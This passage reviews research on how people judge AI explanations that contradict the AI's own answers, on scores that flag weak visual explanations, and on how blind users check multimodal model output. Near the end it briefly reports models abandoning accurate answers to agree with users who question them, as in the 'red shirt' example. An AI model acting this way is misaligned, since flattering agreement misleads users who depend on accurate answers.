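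The second premise may explain why the results differ. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the question. Theta's explanations relied on outside facts that most participants didn't know. Unless they opened a source, these participants could judge an explanation only by how convincing it seemed and whether it contradicted itself.

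### Wrong answers with contradictory explanations

Some of Theta's explanations did contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues had used ChatGPT to write an explanation for the wrong answer to each of their 12 questions, and three of these explanations turned out to conflict with the answer:

- Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered "yes". The explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.
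- Asked whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, Theta answered "skin". The explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- Asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, Theta answered "yes". The explanation mentioned echidnas, which don't.

Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent explanations and 69.7% of those that had contradictory ones. Each question had two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right, and the rise in accuracy from 16.7% to 30.3% is the same result.

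Without an explanation, participants agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers, averaged over responses with and without sources. Agreement when the explanation was contradictory was therefore close to this level. This fits the third premise, since the contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

But most people accepted a wrong answer when the explanation beneath it contained the evidence against it. Participants also rated contradictory explanations almost as highly as consistent ones for how well they justified the answer (5.13 versus 5.59 out of 7). Many participants probably didn't notice the contradictions, although Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to.

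The main weakness of this comparison is that the contradictions weren't randomised. Whether a participant saw an explanation was random, but the contradictory explanations always came with the same three questions. If the wrong answers to those questions were less tempting than those to the other nine, agreement would have been lower even without the contradictions. A fairer test would compare consistent and contradictory explanations for the same wrong answer.

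Participants' written comments provide some direct evidence that the contradictions mattered. Nineteen participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because the response contradicted itself, and one had worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50% than to 66%. The effect is probably real, but the drop of 13.6 percentage points is only a rough estimate of its size.

The experiment also can't show whether contradictions reduce trust in correct answers, because no explanation for a correct answer contained a contradiction. In a follow-up reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 604 people the same kind of task but varied correctness and consistency separately. For example, one response correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that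 diving there "has been completely banned".

Before the task, some participants watched a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who watched the "machines" video became less likely to rely on inconsistent responses. How much a contradiction affects people therefore depends partly on what they believe about the system. Half of the inconsistent responses had correct answers, so this caution can also lead people to reject correct ones.

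### Contradictions in moral judgments about images

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment with images, reported in *Critical or Compliant?* They used 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a collection of pictures with short descriptions of social situations, each labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable based on a consensus among annotators. For each scenario, they prepared one response with the correct verdict, meaning the one that matched the label, and one with the incorrect verdict.

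GPT-4V, a multimodal model, wrote step-by-step reasoning for the responses, and the researchers checked that it was free of errors. They left some of the reasoning clean and planted one error in the rest:

- For an omission, they removed a step that the verdict depended on.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a step to claim the opposite.
- For a hallucination, they added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

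Each of 800 participants saw one response and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
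| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Incorrect | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Incorrect | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was correct, 55% of participants noticed the contradiction, and average trust was 3.10 instead of 4.45. When the verdict was incorrect, 82% noticed it. Most of this increase comes from a greater readiness to report an error of any kind, because reports of errors in clean reasoning also rose, from 4% with a correct verdict to 27% with an incorrect one. A contradiction raised the rate by 51 percentage points when the verdict was correct and 55 points when it was incorrect.

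That readiness may not be a mistake. Reasoning can be coherent and accurately describe the picture but still rest on a moral premise the reader rejects, and some participants may have counted this as an error.

The contradictions mainly reduced deserved trust, lowering agreement with correct verdicts by 1.24 points and with incorrect verdicts by only 0.09. In the experiment with Theta, by contrast, they seem to have protected some people from wrong answers. The results probably differ because of what people could judge for themselves. Most people have their own opinion about a moral situation, so they disagreed with the incorrect verdicts even when the reasoning contained no contradiction, which left little undeserved trust to remove. Theta's questions were hard and its wrong answers were tempting, so contradictions had far more undeserved trust to reduce.

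Some of the fall in trust may also be reasonable. The question was about similar judgments in the future, and a system that has contradicted itself once may do so again. The fall in agreement is harder to justify, because the verdict was still correct.

### Agreement matters more than reasoning

In Park and colleagues' experiment, the verdict affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. Participants trusted a correct verdict with contradictory reasoning (3.10) more than an incorrect verdict with clean reasoning (1.97). Across all responses, agreement correlated with trust at 0.82, while reporting an error correlated at only −0.45 with trust and −0.29 with agreement.

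Park and colleagues infer that people's trust mainly reflects whether they agree with the verdict. The table supports this, but the figure of 0.82 may overstate how closely trust and agreement are linked. It combines correct and incorrect verdicts, which differed greatly on both measures, and participants gave the two ratings one after the other on the same scale.

An error also had little effect on people who missed it. Participants who didn't report the planted error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 for clean reasoning. Those who reported it averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower ratings, because people who already disagreed with the verdict were more likely to report an error.

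The study is less direct evidence about conflicts between explanations and labels than its figures suggest, because the planted contradictions weren't all of that kind. The editing procedure reversed one step that mattered to the verdict, so the new step could conflict with the verdict, with another step or with both. As an invented example, suppose that a picture shows a man in a shop, and the reasoning for "unacceptable" has three steps:

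1. He puts a chocolate bar in his pocket.
2. He leaves without paying for it.
3. Taking it without paying is unfair to the shopkeeper.

If the third step becomes "Taking it without paying is fair to the shopkeeper", the reasoning conflicts with the verdict. If the first step becomes "He leaves the chocolate bar on the shelf", it conflicts with the next two steps, which still support the verdict. Park and colleagues don't separate these cases, so the 55% and 82% show how often people noticed a contradiction anywhere in the response. All three of Theta's contradictions were between the explanation and the answer, but participants in that experiment weren't asked whether they had noticed them.

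The detection rates may also be higher than in everyday use, because the first question prompted people to look for an error. Even then, 45% of those who were shown a contradiction with a correct verdict didn't report it.

Omissions were harder to notice than contradictions, probably because a reader has to realise that something is missing. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six multimodal models. People who overlooked an omission often still relied on the response. In the main results, 27.5% of the people shown an omission missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5% for contradictions. A separate breakdown by verdict gives higher figures for omissions (35% and 42%) and slightly lower ones for contradictions. The two sets of figures don't match, but both show that people were much more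 likely to rely on reasoning with a missing step than on reasoning with a contradiction.

### The effect of a confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely" and "without doubt".

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
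|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it had no clear effect on agreement or trust. A developer who only surveyed users about their trust would therefore miss the drop in error reporting.

The size of the effect on real errors is uncertain, because the percentages seem to include answers about clean reasoning. They average about 46%, close to the 47.6% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58.2% for the three kinds with errors. So some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was strongest for omissions, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors.

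### When a contradiction helps

The third premise of the argument is too strong. Theta's explanation about Brazil did not support the answer "yes", but it contained the figures a reader needed to reject that answer. For a reader who noticed the contradiction, it was more useful than a consistent explanation would have been.

A contradiction can also prompt people to investigate. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. In one session, ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions to check the details, and reached the correct answer.

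Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern when people considered the reasoning unhelpful. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated the full reasoning as helpful and 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Unhelpful reasoning came with wrong answers more often, so distrusting it helped participants judge the answers correctly. But participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, and some may have rated the reasoning as unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

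A reader who notices a contradiction still has to decide which part to believe, and the results from reasoning models give no general rule. When the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the reasoning was more often right in Huang and colleagues' results, but the final answer was more often right in Cao and colleagues'. Unless users know how a particular model tends to fail, they should respond to a contradiction by checking the answer rather than switching to whatever the explanation supports.

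Many people don't notice when an explanation contradicts its verdict, so Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. This may be feasible, since the six multimodal models in Park and colleagues' study identified 70–94% of the planted contradictions. Highlighting would make existing errors easier to see, unlike training a model to write explanations that suit its labels. Neither team tested whether highlighting improves people's decisions, and it could lead people to reject more correct answers.

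### Justifying an answer and reporting how the model reached it

The argument about trust also depends on what an explanation is for. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean text that gives reasons why an answer is correct, whether or not those reasons reflect how the model produced it. By this definition, the explanation about Brazil failed to justify the answer, but it was not meant to describe what happened inside the model.

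Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Four of them got this impression from step-by-step solutions and two from the presence of sources. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation" because people find them useful.

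When an explanation contradicts the model's answer, people who treat the explanation as a justification lose their reason to believe that answer. Those who treat it as a report of how the model reached the answer also learn that the report was incomplete or false, which gives them grounds to doubt the system's other reports. This second group is also more easily misled by a consistent explanation, which may convince them that the model relied on evidence it didn't use.

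Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a position paper that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. They want researchers to measure whether explanations are "actionable", meaning that they help people make and act on better-informed decisions. But they also maintain that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

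These two positions are hard to combine. If an explanation is an argument, its value depends on whether its claims are true and support the conclusion. Brazil's population doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a reader who has checked the figures can safely use them. Faithfulness matters more for other uses that Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss, such as auditing or contesting an automated decision. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. If the decision actually depended on the applicant's postcode, proving a higher income won't change it.

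One of their proposals is to restrict a model to giving arguments, without a final decision. In medicine, it could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. This would prevent contradictions between labels and explanations because there would be no label, but the arguments could still be false or leave out something important.

Herrewijnen and colleagues offer no experiment to support this, but Palod and colleagues came close to testing it when they showed some participants arguments for and against an answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, these participants accepted 7.3 percentage points more correct answers and 7.3 points fewer wrong ones. No other condition improved both rates by as much. The result is promising but uncertain because there were so few participants, and they could still see which answer the model had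 chosen.

To treat explanations as arguments, people must also be able to evaluate them. They can see a contradiction in the text, but they may not be able to tell from the text that a claim about a picture is false. He and colleagues studied this problem with people who had no access to the image.

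## Explanations for people who cannot see the image

Blind and low-vision people use multimodal LLMs to read labels, identify objects and find out what is around them. Sighted users can compare the answer with the picture, but blind users often have only the answer and its explanation. Someone directing a remote robot over a connection too slow for video has the same difficulty. If the robot's model reports that a corridor is clear because the floor is empty, the operator can't look at the floor to check.

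Explanations matter to people who cannot see the image. In a study of robot guide dogs, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people who were more satisfied with the robot's explanations also tended to trust it more, but a satisfying explanation can still be wrong.

Blind people have ways to check what an AI system tells them. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes them testing tools in low-risk situations, using their other senses, asking sighted people and comparing apps. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one person caught a measurement error because they already knew the subject. But these checks take effort and often fail. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision participants retook photos from new angles and against new backgrounds, but identified only half of the system's errors.

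Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Participants asked 549 follow-up questions that their photos could answer, and 122 of the replies (22.2%) were wholly or partly false. The rate was 34.6% for questions about text, and the errors included wrong medication doses. Participants still rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Some of that trust was deserved, because 91.8% of the app's opening descriptions contained nothing made up. But low ratings typically came when people could check the answer immediately. When one man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, the app said it didn't, and he learned that it did only because a friend was nearby.

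### A wrong answer with a supportive explanation

He and colleagues give an example in which a model had to answer, "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" It chose "noon", but the correct answer was "afternoon". Its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly suggested the sun was at its peak. The claim about the shadows was false, and the explanation omitted the time on the clock.

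To measure how well the explanation supported each of three options, the researchers used an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. They first masked every mention of the options in the explanation so that the model couldn't just match words. The probability was 0.98 for "noon", and 0.72 and 0.01 for the other two options.

The explanation is therefore almost perfectly consistent with a wrong label. The entailment model, like a person who can't see the photo, has no way to check the explanation against it, so a false claim about the sun supports "noon" as well as a true one would.

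### Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness

He and colleagues propose two scores to accompany an explanation. Visual Fidelity is their measure of grounding, based on yes-or-no questions about the picture. Answering "yes" confirms a claim in the explanation, and GPT-4o is the default judge. If K is the number of questions,

Visual Fidelity = (number of "yes" answers) / K

Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer relative to the alternatives. Let E′ be the explanation with the options masked. For each option aⱼ, a language model combines the question and the option into a statement hⱼ, such as "The photo reflects noon". If a₀ is the chosen answer,

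Contrastiveness = P(E′ entails h₀) / Σⱼ P(E′ entails hⱼ)

In the "noon" example, the judge confirmed half of the visual claims, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The other calculations are

Contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57

Product = 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.29

The table shows two more of the published examples. In one, the model had to describe the surface a cat was sitting on in front of a computer screen. In the other, it had to identify the white substance on some cupcakes.

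| Answer | Correct answer | Support for the answer | Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Afternoon | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Empty | Crowded | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Icing | Icing | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A user who judged by support alone would trust both wrong answers and doubt the correct one. The explanation about icing supported that answer only moderately, but it gave almost no support to butter, mayonnaise or ice cream.

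The Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness scores each cover a weakness of the other. An explanation can describe the picture accurately but leave out the detail that settles the question, and this wouldn't lower its Visual Fidelity score. Contrastiveness doesn't take the picture into account, so an invented detail can raise it.

Multiplying the scores doesn't solve every problem, because Visual Fidelity gives each claim equal weight. Suppose the explanation for "noon" had said that the building has a clock, the street is sunlit and the clock shows twelve. If only the last claim were false, Visual Fidelity would be 2/3. A clock showing twelve would rule out the alternatives, so Contrastiveness might be 0.98. The product would then be 0.65, more than twice the original score, for the same wrong answer. A description of a medicine bottle that gets everything right except the dose would also score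 well.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A useful score should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. He and colleagues measured this with discriminability, the average score for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. They tested three models on 500 questions from A-OKVQA, the general-knowledge test, and 500 from VizWiz, a set of photos and questions from blind people.

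| Score | A-OKVQA: LLaVA-1.5-7B | A-OKVQA: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A-OKVQA: GPT-4o | VizWiz: LLaVA-1.5-7B | VizWiz: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VizWiz: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the answer | 0.106 | 0.247 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.158 | −0.130 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.181 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.243 | 0.283 | 0.248 | – | – | – |
| Product | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.266 | – | – | – |

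Support for the answer gives some indication of whether it is correct, especially for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the difference in support between right and wrong answers is usually small, and for GPT-4o on VizWiz, wrong answers have more support than right ones. The product separates right from wrong answers best on A-OKVQA.

The version He and colleagues published in July 2026 also covers MMMU-Pro, a harder test with questions from many academic subjects. The product worked less well there. Its discriminability for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.090, compared with 0.169 for Visual Fidelity alone and 0.055 for the probability that LLaVA itself assigned to its answer. On A-OKVQA, that probability had reached 0.252 without any judge model, so adding a judge model helps less on easy questions.

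On VizWiz, Visual Fidelity didn't reliably separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues mainly blame the reference answers. For one city photo, the references included "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers", so GPT-4o's "downtown Toronto" counted as wrong, although a bank's logo in the picture supported it. An expert examined 20 GPT-4o answers that counted as wrong but had Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 valid. The number was five for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

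This explains part of the failure, but the other eight GPT-4o answers were wrong despite their high scores. The results also depended on which model was the judge. With the same reference answers, discriminability was 0.024 when GPT-4o judged its own explanations and 0.104 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged them. With Gemma-3n-E4B as the judge, it was −0.048.

A more practical problem with contrastiveness is that blind users' questions don't come with a list of options. He et al. had GPT-4o invent three plausible wrong answers to each VizWiz question, but they gave it the correct answers, which an app wouldn't have. Even with that help, invented options made the score less informative. When the researchers replaced the original wrong options in A-OKVQA with invented ones, discriminability fell from 0.243–0.283 to 0.111–0.158.

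### Showing the scores to people

He and colleagues then tested whether the scores help people decide when to believe a model. Participants read a question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer and its explanation, but didn't see the picture. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or chose "unsure". Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each, and didn't know that five of the ten were wrong. They earned ten cents for each correct judgment and lost ten cents for each mistake.

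The table shows the main results for A-OKVQA. Accuracy leaves out "unsure" responses, while the last two columns include them.

| Shown with the explanation | Unsure | Accuracy | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Random score | 14.3% | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 7.3% | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 9.0% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
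| Both scores | 10.7% | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product | 9.3% | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Showing the product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut false belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. This was the highest accuracy in the study, but false belief fell slightly further, to 44.4%, when the researchers labelled the same number as Visual Fidelity. Even a random number cut false belief by 10 points, so much of the reduction may come from people being more cautious when they see any score. The random number also made people reject more correct answers, and their accuracy barely changed. The stronger evidence for the product is that people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer correct ones. They still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

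In a second experiment, participants saw the answer first, then the explanation, then a score. Averaged over seven groups judging A-OKVQA answers, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 70.8% after the answer alone to 24.4% after the explanation. The explanations made people much more willing to decide, but accuracy among the remaining responses rose only from 58.6% to 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

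Descriptions in words sometimes worked better than numbers. Instead of a Visual Fidelity score, some participants saw up to two claims that the judge had confirmed and up to two that it hadn't. On VizWiz, accuracy was 59.4% with no score, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the list of claims. False belief in wrong answers fell from 55.3% with no score to 44.7% with the number and 42.0% with the list. This format may suit blind users best, because it needs no alternative answers and identifies which detail to check.

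Nothing in the study by He and colleagues indicates that any participant was blind. They recruited native English speakers with university degrees in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, and they call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people. Hiding a picture from crowdworkers reproduces the missing information but not the rest of a blind person's situation. A blind person usually knows where they took the photo and why, may be holding the object, and can ask another question. A wrong dose could also harm them, whereas the study's participants had only ten cents at stake.

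### Relying on a second model

People who can't see the image can't check the first model's explanation or the judge model's answers. To estimate the judge's reliability, three experts examined 210 verification questions drawn from 100 explanations. They found that 95.2% of the questions were properly based on the explanation and the picture, and that the judge answered 95.0% correctly. But with only about two questions per explanation, one wrong answer can change an explanation's score by half.

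Agreement on whole explanations was lower. Cohen's kappa between the Visual Fidelity score and two human experts was 0.51 and 0.49, compared with 0.68 between the experts. The experts had to fail an explanation if any visual detail was wrong, while the automatic score passed it if at least half of the details were confirmed, which may partly explain the lower agreement. For example, the explanation for "noon", which scored exactly 0.50, would pass the automatic test but fail the human one.

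The judge may also be biased towards answering "yes". A "yes" to any verification question counts in the explanation's favour, and the open models in the visual entailment tests tended to accept any sentence they were given. The 95.0% figure doesn't rule out this bias in GPT-4o, because it combines results for true and false claims. If most claims are true, a judge that nearly always answers "yes" will usually be right.

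Research on a related task gives more reason for caution. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had multimodal models choose the better of two answers about a picture. Removing the picture lowered the judges' accuracy by about four percentage points at most. GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the worse one. But judges often answered correctly when asked the original question directly. Short yes-or-no questions may therefore avoid much of this problem, though Zou and colleagues didn't test them.

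The judge in the user study, GPT-4o, was also much stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model whose work it checked. On the full set of A-OKVQA questions, GPT-4o was right 91.0% of the time and LLaVA 69.6%. Someone with access to both would do better to ask GPT-4o directly. The user study didn't cover the harder case, in which the user's assistant is already the best model available.

### Other ways to reveal errors

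Blind users may not want uncertainty expressed as a single number. *The Perceptual Gap* (2026) describes interviews in which blind and low-vision people complained that their apps expressed it only as a confidence score. In He and colleagues' study, the condition with the highest accuracy used this format, presenting the product as the AI's confidence in its explanation.

An alternative is to show where several models disagree. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people. Some descriptions came from a single response, while others combined nine, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to identify unreliable claims.

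Participants given a single description flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture and rated the description's reliability at 5.78 out of 7. With a version combining nine responses, they flagged 2.62 claims and the rating fell to 3.93. They remained selective, as false alarms made up 5 of 24 reports with single descriptions and 13 of 118 with the combined version. But nine responses contain more errors than one, so participants also had more to find. The researchers had chosen difficult pictures, and on easier ones the same scepticism could lead people to reject good descriptions.

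The single descriptions gave participants few useful clues. More than half of their reports cited a lack of detail, which doesn't show that a claim is false. With the combined version, 94% of reports cited inconsistency. Contradictions between models can help people who can't see the picture, just as contradictions within a response helped some sighted users. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because different models can make the same mistake.

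Some blind and low-vision users already check a model's answers by hand. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. Another scans the barcode on a can first, then checks whether the AI's description matches. The barcode is the better check because it doesn't depend on the model.

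Participants also tended to blame themselves for errors. One explained them as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the photo was taken in poor lighting or from the wrong distance. Someone who blames the photo may keep trusting a model that has misread a good photo. A warning that separates poor photos from doubtful claims could help, but Visual Fidelity doesn't make this distinction.

Most of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed preferred explanations they could question. One described asking, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", after which the model apologised and changed the colour to maroon. The new answer may be more accurate, but the user can't tell whether the model corrected a mistake or changed its answer only because it was questioned. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues warn that such models often agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

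Touch can provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's wording. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a map that 14 blind and low-vision people explored with a finger on a laptop trackpad. The trackpad vibrated when the finger reached a place, and an AI assistant answered spoken questions. If the assistant described one building as north-east of another, participants could check the direction by touch. This can reveal the assistant's mistakes, but not errors in the map data, which the assistant and the trackpad share.
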